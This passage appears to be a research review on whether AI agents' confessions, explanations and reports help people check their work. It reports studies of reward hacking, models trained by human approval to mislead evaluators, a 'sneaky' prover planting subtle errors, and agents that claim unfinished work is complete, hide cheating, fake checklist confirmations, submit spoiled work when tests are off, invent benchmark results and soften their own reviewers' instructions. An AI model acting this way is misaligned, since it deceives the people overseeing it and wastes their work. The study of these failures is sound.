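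They then gave the model, GPT-4.1, an ordinary task along with a secret one. In one case, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. The researchers told it to keep this confidential, and afterwards asked whether it had a hidden objective. The untrained model always denied having one, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

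The result shows that honesty training on simple questions can affect reports on long tasks, even when the model has been told to lie. Part of the effect may be disobedience, because the training also reduced how often the model followed its system instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was not the main cause. The model could also read the secret in its instructions and only had to repeat it, whereas an agent that drifted into a bad choice halfway through an experiment has no such text to repeat.

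In another experiment, they used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually by giving the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call those answers false, most of the gain in honesty on the long tasks disappeared. When they trained it to call them true, as it apparently believed, much of the gain came back. The model had been learning to report its beliefs, and labels that contradicted those beliefs interfered with this. Rewarding a model for admitting errors it can't see is therefore unlikely to teach it honesty.

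### Known shortcuts and unnoticed errors

Confessions can help a researcher only with problems that the agent recognises. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers some evidence of how often agents recognise their own shortcuts. It planted an optional shortcut in each of its machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two AI judges had classed as reward hacking. In 404 runs (59.3%), the agent identified a specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291 of the 681, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

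A confession should be most useful in cases like those 291 runs, because the agent had already described the problem and only needed to identify it as a problem. In the other 277 runs, the agent wrote at most general remarks about overfitting. Some of those agents may have recognised the shortcut without mentioning it, and a confession might reveal that. An agent that hadn't recognised the shortcut would omit it even from an honest confession.

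How far a checker can trust a clean confession depends on what share of its errors the agent knows about. Suppose an agent delivers 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and, as in the hallucination tests, flags 93% of the errors it knows about and 21% of its correct results. It can't tell an unnoticed error from a correct result, so it also flags 21% of the errors it hasn't noticed.

| Errors the agent knows about | Wrong results with a clean confession | Share of clean confessions that are wrong |
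|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 of 20 | 9 | 12% |
| None | 16 | 20% |

In the last row, a researcher learns nothing from reading the confessions, because 20% of the results were wrong to begin with. The quantity d − a, which determines whether reports are worth reading, falls from 0.72 in the first row to 0.36 in the second and zero in the third. Training can make an agent more willing to report the errors it knows about, but the agent would move up a row only if training made it better at research.

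A model can find an error while writing a confession, because it has to go through its instructions again. With the letter, it only had to count some words again. Claude Fable 5 missed four runs in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. To find them while writing a confession, it would have had to open its original plan and compare it with the list of finished runs. Without that check, even an honest confession would have repeated the mistaken claim that every run was complete.

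## Do explanations help people check, or only persuade them?

An honest report saves work only if readers can use it to tell right results from wrong ones, but they may accept a wrong result because the explanation sounds sensible. Researchers were studying this problem before AI agents became common. They usually gave people a system's advice on a decision, with or without an explanation, and counted how often people followed it. In many of these experiments, an explanation made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong.

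*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the system reached it. Suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the system, the reader can't tell from them whether the review ends by calling the film terrible. But if a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

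An explanation that lets the reader check an answer doesn't have to describe how the system found it. The Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result establishes the theorem even though it differs from the argument in the paper. A checkable explanation can also make an unreliable system useful. Suppose a person gets 80% of answers right by herself, and the system gets 60% right. If its explanations always let her tell whether it is right, she can accept its correct answers and work out the other 40% herself. She then gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% right, assuming the system's mistakes aren't concentrated on the questions she finds hard.

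Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of these, the explanation didn't let people verify the system's answer, and in those tasks the person and system together never clearly did better than either alone. In the other five, the explanation did allow verification, and the combination always did better. This evidence is limited because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. Better evidence comes from one of the five, a study that deliberately varied how hard checking was.

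### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four possible exits from a maze could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

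The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. They expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On that view, an explanation should reduce overreliance if checking it takes much less effort than solving the maze, but not if it takes about as much.

| Participants | Comparison | Maze | Estimated difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
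|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | No explanation minus highlighted route | Easy, 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | | Medium, 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | | Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 340, half of them from the study above | Written directions minus highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 114 | No explanation minus highlighted route | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
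| | Bonus of 1 cent minus bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates come from a statistical model and aren't percentages. If they are in log-odds, as their sizes suggest, a typical participant's odds of accepting a wrong answer in hard mazes were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted route (e^1.74). In easy mazes the route made no clear difference, presumably because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

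The comparison with written directions is the most relevant to agents' reports. Directions such as "left, up, right, up" contain the same information as the highlighted route, but the reader has to trace them through the maze. Participants given written directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the route, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all. A report can thus fail to help a reader who would have to do too much work to find an error, even if it contains all the information she needs.

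Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making the errors obvious. In one version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer. But a program has to detect the crossing before it can change the colour, and that program could reject the answer without human help. Explanations this clear are therefore available only where a program can already check the answer reliably.

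Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a route that visibly broke a rule, but a wrong research result often comes with an explanation in which each visible step is fine, like the traces that missed the function handling a missing build directory. Fok and Weld describe a version of the maze that is closer to this, in which the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest and highlights the route to that exit. A reader can see that the route is legal, but not that the other exits are further away. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to all three exits would solve the problem. That would help, but the reader could confirm only that the routes are legal and compare their lengths. She would still have to search the maze to know that no shorter route exists.

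Many research claims have this form. For example, a reader can rerun two training methods to see which scores higher, but can't tell from the scores whether the agent tuned both with equal care.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to produce explanations that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tested what happens without this training. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and later in training much of its working became unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained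 model's solutions as on those of a less trained one.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy uses two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, which was trained with about a thousandth as much computing power, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In each of several training rounds, the verifier first learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions, including those the prover wrote in earlier rounds. The prover then practises writing solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

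The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1. For a solution that scores 0.8 above the average, the rewards are:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky prover | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The sneaky prover is there to find the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts any solution written in a confident tone, the sneaky prover will adopt that tone, and in the next round the verifier will learn to ignore the tone. The helpful prover then has to convince the verifier in ways that wrong solutions can't easily imitate.

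Sneaky solutions from early in training contained several blunders, such as 45 + 90 = 110. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly and correct except that it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That error raises the paint needed from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. A reader can catch it by redoing one division, but she has to pick the right one.

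For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had up to 45 seconds per solution, and left out four contractors whose answers were no better than chance. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those of the model before reinforcement learning, and far more of them were correct. So as the model got better at mathematics, the training kept its solutions readable but didn't make them more readable than they had been at the start.

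People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, but this came from a pilot with only ten people. They judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to be trained on solutions labeled right or wrong. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and the solutions became hard to read with one as large as the prover.

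Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the legibility tax by working out its answer first and writing a checkable solution afterwards. Kim and Lee tried a version of this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained one model to solve the problems and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answers. They penalised the translator for making wrong answers convincing. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%.

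So the tax may be avoidable, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't ask people to judge the translations. They also note that their single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. With research agents, one agent could work in whatever way suits it best, and another could write the account for the reader. That account wouldn't show how the first agent found the result, but the reader wouldn't need to know this if she could use the account to check the result.

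### Training a model on approval

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the helpful prover for being both right and convincing. Developers often can't tell whether an answer is right, so they reward answers people approve of. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model with human feedback affects the people who check its answers. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators saw the story, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Ten students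 had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Questions, reward model built for this task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
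| Judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, so almost all the extra approval was undeserved. With the reward model built for the task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

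After training, the model argued more consistently and supported wrong answers with selected or invented quotations. Before training, the evidence it invented was sometimes nonsensical. An evaluator could have looked up each quotation, but few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, so many probably relied on the argument instead.

In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checking programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. In one example, the trained model's program was wrong but passed every test the evaluator wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's program, which was also wrong, passed 58.3%. The trained model's code also had fewer separate functions and was harder to follow, which made evaluators rely more on their tests.

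In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) question whether this training was typical. They examined the code and found that during training the stories had been cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but a more persuasive argument could still raise its reward. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

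Chandna and colleagues repaired the experiment that used the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and let it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, the reward didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the programming experiment or the human study.

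The critique undermines the claim that standard training makes models mislead people, at least for the question-answering task. But evaluators with limited time still accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs. Training agents to write reports could repeat the fault in the setup. A grader who gets only the report, without the logs or data, can't check it against the evidence, just as a reward model that wasn't given the story can't check an answer against it.

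### People checking agents in 2026

*PageGuide* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that an explanation can help people check an answer without taking more time. It tested a browser extension that shows people the evidence for an agent's answer on the web page itself. For answers based on text, participants' accuracy rose from 67% to 81%, while the average time stayed at 70 seconds. For images and charts, accuracy rose from 63% to 74% and the average time fell from 87 to 78 seconds. People confirmed right answers faster and caught more wrong ones. Without the evidence, 15% of participants said they couldn't confirm what the agent had done.

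A link to the source may not be enough to check an agent's answer. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people verify the work of web agents, describes an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location before it answers. Someone who follows the agent's link may see the page without those settings and have to redo the search.

Better organised accounts seem to help less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps mixed with summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgments weren't meaningfully more accurate. The added speed is still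 useful, but the added confidence is a risk because it may lead reviewers to skip a full check they would otherwise have done.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers, 70% of which were correct. Some had only the source PDF, while others had one of two automated tools that supplied supporting information. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people whose supporting information came from a language model accepted more answers and trusted the AI more.

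Average accuracy can hide how often people accept wrong answers, the error that matters most to a researcher. Suppose two people each judge 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. One rejects 7 right answers and accepts 5 wrong ones, while the other rejects 2 right answers and accepts 10 wrong ones. Both are 88% accurate, but the second accepts twice as many wrong answers. A study of reports should therefore count the two kinds of error separately and also measure how long checking takes.

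*PageGuide* and the highlighted route in the mazes gave people something they could compare with the answer directly, while the trained model's arguments in Wen and colleagues' study mostly gave them a reason to agree. Explanations seem to help people check, rather than only persuade them, when they expose a step that the reader can test in much less time than redoing the work would take. Being detailed or well organised isn't enough, as the written directions showed.

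It's less clear how far this applies to research. Most of these tasks took a minute or two, and none took more than about ten minutes, whereas checking a research result can take days and may require an expert. Few studies appear to measure both how long people take to check research and how many errors they make. The surveys and records of pull-request review don't show which changes were wrong, so they can't be used to measure reviewers' errors. Logs that link each number in a paper to the run that produced it could help readers in the way *PageGuide* does, but nothing comparable exists for the claim that an experiment was a fair test of its hypothesis.

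A reader can also protect herself by forming a view before she reads the explanation. Fok and Weld note that people who see the explanation first tend to stay close to it. paulgp found the problem with his agent's monthly data by comparing its results with published ones, not by following the agent's log. But Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures to make people think first, such as having them wait before they saw the AI's explanation, led them to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a laboratory that asks its reviewers which report format they prefer could choose the one that helps them least.

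## Two agent-run projects judged by the original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent's research checked by reviewers who already knew the answer, which reviewers rarely do. Two groups had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. The team gave an agent the main research question of each paper, and that paper's lead author then reviewed what the agent wrote. In this setup, which the team calls a shadow evaluation, the agent can't find the answer online and the reviewer has spent months on the same problem.

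### The questions and the budgets

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute supplied a question about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The question was whether a persona can be split into separate traits, and whether a developer can control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual alternative is to change activations, the temporary values a model computes as it runs. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test of whether they affect a behaviour the agent hadn't trained the model to show.

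Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied a question about TabPFN and similar models, which read some labelled rows of a data table and predict the labels of new rows without retraining. If the new rows come from a different population, the model's accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but not when a change is harmless. The alarm had to work without the correct labels for the new rows and use some special feature of these models.

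Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had 120 hours, a computer, rented GPUs and web access, and could start subagents. One subagent could act as a referee, given only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

The team stepped in three times. They fixed a bug that crashed the harness, and they asked both agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable. They also added 24 hours, because both agents had submitted drafts that their own referee rejected and had listed what they would do with more time.

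| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the model | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| Spent on graphics processors | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Exploring ideas | 42 hours planned, 5 used | Chose its main finding about 40 hours early |
| Agent's own referee | 4 reviews, all rejections | 10 reviews, all rejections |
| Stanford reviewer | 2 reviews, both acceptances | 2 reviews, both acceptances |
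| Original author's score, from 1 to 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

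The agents then gave up those ideas too quickly. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods, got some positive results from the first, and never tried the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours. The team had set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, but a subagent could waive it and did so at the first request in the Personas run.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

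The Personas paper studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It reported that training for the same trait several times changes the weights in similar directions, and that the directions for different traits have little in common. It also acknowledged that changing weights works no better than changing activations when the two methods have equal capacity.

The TabPFN paper claimed that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the data if the data look the same, and that a model's internal signals don't help detect the other kinds of change. It also proposed a simple alarm based only on the model's predictions. This alarm beat two published methods on artificial data.

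Wrong results were not a major reason for the rejections, and neither author showed that a reported number was false. The team read the agents' code and the raw records of their model calls, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Each agent also supplied a script to reproduce all its results. Misattributed numbers were common in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, but tracing numbers would probably have revealed little here. The exception is the TabPFN alarm, because the paper's main text and appendix describe different procedures and Nguyen couldn't tell which had produced a key table.

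The first negative claim in the TabPFN paper is true because an alarm without access to the new labels can't detect a change that affects only the labels. The second may well be true too, since Nguyen wrote that in his experience these signals don't work. But he rejected the paper's argument for it as "proof by example" because it concluded from a handful of failed signals that no signal could succeed.

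The evidence for the positive claim was thin too. The test on real changes in data did not include the published methods, and the new alarm scored only 0.60 there, compared with 0.76 on artificial changes. Guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen also thought the alarm copied one of two earlier methods, depending on which description of the alarm was right.

In the Personas paper, Africa objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The agent had picked its five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten traits. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a fixed list, so a model could pass just by picking up vocabulary. Africa also couldn't see what anyone would use the method for.

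Both authors complained about the writing, even after the rewrite. The Personas paper had no charts of its results, while the original authors' paper had 15 figures, and both agents' papers broke the nine-page limit. Africa found the prose so heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty about its limitations, but he couldn't quickly tell which points were important. Even when an agent reports its weaknesses fully, the reader may still have to do most of the checking, because she has to work out which weaknesses are fatal and which are trivial.

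Before the runs, the team surveyed 12 collaborators. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an author would give the agent's paper at least a weak acceptance. Of the 11 who predicted specific events, 9 expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors and 7 expected selective reporting of results, but neither happened. Ten of the 12 correctly expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, such as experiments too small to give conclusive results.

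Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviews were not blind. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the research question in his own way. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative result. But the reviewers' objections are specific, and other researchers can check them because the team published the reviews, code and logs.

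### A second model

The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work.

The new agent, by contrast, used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it started larger experiments late and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It also found and used a real dataset with a natural change, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes and turned to real ones only in its final experiments. The new agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly, but the team still judged the experiments too small and saw no new contribution. This verdict comes from the team alone, because the published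 reviews by the original authors cover only the two Opus papers.

The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or harness. Newer models may do better, but Lee and colleagues' benchmark included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and no submission met the scientists' standard there either.

### Good reviews and selective reports

The agents' own referee noticed much of what the authors noticed, though it had only the PDF. The team compared its final reviews with the authors' and found these matches, among others:

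| Paper | Original author | Agent's own referee |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and chosen to be unlike each other, which makes the test easy |
| Personas | The word count may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| TabPFN | A few failures can't show that nothing works | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
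| TabPFN | The alarm repeats earlier methods | The alarm is off-the-shelf and weak |
| TabPFN | The agent rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | Beating a rebuilt version proves less than beating the released code |

The team chose these pairs after reading both sets of reviews, and a longer list of complaints is more likely to contain a match. The last self-review of the Personas paper listed 20 weaknesses, compared with 7 in Africa's review. Even so, the matches include the objections the authors considered most damaging.

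The agents made poor use of these reviews. They dealt with minor comments but answered the fundamental ones by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over with a new approach, although both had time and money left. This was partly because referees list fatal flaws alongside formatting complaints, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

A worse fault is that both agents' final reports gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer's acceptances, citing them as important context. That reviewer was the most lenient one available and accepted all four drafts it saw. The other two outside tools gave no verdict but were far more critical. The agents had disclosed in their completion reports at the first deadline that their own referee leaned towards rejection, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader of the final reports would have got a better impression of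 the papers than the reviews as a whole supported.

A review can thus be informative even when a summary of it is misleading. The same is true of experiments when an agent runs one 20 times and reports only the best run. Suppose that four independent reviewers each accept a bad paper 20% of the time. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so an agent that can choose which review to quote can usually report an acceptance. An easy remedy is for the harness to send every review to the reader unedited, or for the reader to choose one reviewer in advance and look only at that verdict.

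### Could AI reviewers screen agents' papers?

The team suggests that AI reviews might distinguish good research from bad, because the agents' own referee kept rejecting work that the original authors also rejected. They add that they can't establish the referee's accuracy from two bad papers, which a referee that rejects everything would also have rejected.

The study offers only weak evidence about d in the earlier formula, the share of bad papers that the referee flags, and none about a, the share of good papers that it flags needlessly. The 14 self-reviews are of successive drafts of two papers, so they amount to about two independent tests. A referee that catches only half of all bad papers would flag both papers a quarter of the time. The Stanford reviewer flagged neither. One could begin to estimate a by giving the same referee the human authors' two papers, along with other papers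 of known quality.

One result counts in the referee's favour. The TabPFN agent added caveats and revised its paper through ten rounds of review, but the score stayed at 4 out of 10. However, nobody had trained the agent to raise that score. The team notes that developers could use a reliable reviewer as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, and an agent trained that way would get far more than ten attempts to find what raises its score. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained for approval, and polished write-ups have misled AI reviewers before.

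A referee that sees only a PDF is especially easy to fool, because an invented experiment can look just like a real one. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, a study of 117 papers written by agents, gives fabricated results as one reason its AI reviewer fell short. It found that none of the papers came close to the standard of a leading conference. An AI referee would be a safer screen if the agent never saw its verdicts and people fully checked random samples of both the papers it accepted and those it rejected.

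Screening whole papers also discards any good findings in the bad ones. The Personas agent found that a model can learn the style of a badly behaved model without starting to behave badly. Africa called this significant because it goes against what earlier work suggests. A laboratory that discarded every paper its AI referee rejected would have lost this finding.

### How long the judgment took

The team doesn't report how many hours the reviews took, but says that grading in depth takes an expert days, which is why they studied only two papers. If Africa spent about 20 hours reviewing the Personas paper, and that time is worth more than about $76 an hour, the review cost more than the $1,522 spent on producing the paper.

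The team also spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. In May, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a bare pass or fail isn't credible evidence of what an agent can do. The logs showed when each agent had stopped exploring and what it had left untried. The authors could reject the papers without that information, so the log analysis helped explain the failures but wasn't needed to detect them.

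No document from the agents clearly shortened the reviews. The papers slowed their readers down. The reproduction scripts could confirm the numbers, but the original authors objected mainly to other things. The self-reviews had the best chance of helping, because an expert who reads that the traits were hand-picked can confirm it in minutes. But nothing in the study indicates that Africa and Nguyen used them, and nobody measured review time with and without them. A report limited to the three most serious objections might help more than a list of 20 if the agent could pick the right three, but these agents showed little sign that they could.

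The 20 hours also don't include the months that Africa and Nguyen had already spent on the same questions. Nguyen recognised the earlier methods behind the alarm and knew from his own work that the internal signals fail. A referee without that background would have needed longer or missed more, and a question that nobody has answered yet has no original author who could check the work.

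## Alignment research and other work that is hard to check

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of it concerns open questions, such as whether a training method that makes today's models honest will also work on a more capable model that doesn't exist yet. There is no clean way to verify answers to questions like this.

False acceptances can also do more harm here than in most research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents help to align their more capable successors. The agents might sabotage the work, or they might find no solution, in which case people would at least know that the agents had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry that, even without sabotage, the agents might produce convincing research with a serious error that neither people nor other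 agents notice, and everyone would wrongly believe the next model was safe.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described giving long, difficult tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They tended to skip the parts that were hard to do and hard to test, and their summaries listed so much completed work that the gaps were easy to miss.

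In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. The agent's summary called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. That was true, but few readers would have guessed from it that the conversion hadn't happened.

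The agents' lists of limitations had the same fault. They might mention a missing piece as a limitation or as future work without making clear that Greenblatt had asked for it. He tried requiring them to complete a checklist and print a confirmation before stopping, but they sometimes printed the confirmation without having completed the checklist.

Some agents also cheated and didn't mention it. Greenblatt had several agents work separately on a task with a numerical score, and one got a much better score by cheating. He then asked another agent to describe the approaches and merge them. Its description contained enough detail for a careful reader to spot the cheating but didn't point it out, so he wasted time merging and tuning a worthless method.

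This is one expert's testimony and gives no general error rate. Greenblatt says his tasks are unusually hard, open-ended and autonomous, which probably makes these problems more common. But other experts have had similar trouble. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote a paper with Claude and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the underlying errors. It had also left one kind of uncertainty out of an error band because it considered the result too large.

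### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking", meaning a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks it comes from a collection of habits that earned the agents high scores in training, aided by motivated reasoning, rather than from a plan to deceive.

Greenblatt suspects that the cause is the way developers grade hard tasks during reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent can complete a task 40% of the time. If it always admits failure, its average reward is 0.4. If it disguises its failures and the grader misses half of them, its average reward rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If a test catches every failure, disguising them adds no reward. Training would therefore encourage disguising failures most on the tasks where users are least able to notice it. The explanation is plausible, but he infers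 it from the agents' behaviour and doesn't test it.

Experiments on DeepSeek v4 Pro, an open-weight model, provide some evidence that models consider what a grader will catch. Researchers asked the model to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the pull request as a draft. The model could measure its own results, but the project's automatic test of speed and appearance was switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts, noted that no test would catch this, and submitted the work as finished.

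The researchers reran the model many times from a point just before one of these decisions. When they added a notice that the test was back on, the model stopped submitting spoiled charts. A notice that the test was still off had little effect.

In another run, the same warning that the test was back on didn't make the model more cautious, apparently because it had concluded that its work was good enough to pass a check. The computer was busy, so the measured times jumped between 164 and 811 milliseconds and never fell below 150. The model reasoned that the program would be fast enough on a quieter machine and submitted it. In 38 of 100 repetitions of the final step, it also invented benchmark results for its description of the change.

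### When agents review other agents

A researcher who can't read everything might have a second agent review the first one's work. Greenblatt found that this gave a reasonable picture in simple cases if he told the reviewer not to trust existing write-ups. On harder work, he found four problems:

- When agents start their own reviewers, they sometimes give them instructions that lead to milder reviews.
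- Write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that an agent has achieved something it hasn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions were to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done.
- A reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheat accomplish less but look better.
- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and what kind to look for.

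The poor ratings are especially harmful to someone who runs many agents and keeps the top-rated result. Suppose 30% of runs cheat, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and approves every honest run. Undetected cheats then make up 6% of all runs and about 8% of approved runs (6 / 76). If the undetected cheats also get the highest ratings, someone who keeps the top-rated of ten runs will end up with a cheat 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

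Greenblatt also noticed that AI reviewers judged a project less well if other AI reviewers had guided it, because the agents had already adapted their work to satisfy a similar reader. He estimates that prompts and reviewers designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He had to use his own judgment to design them, so a general-purpose reviewer would probably do worse.

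### Asking the agent directly

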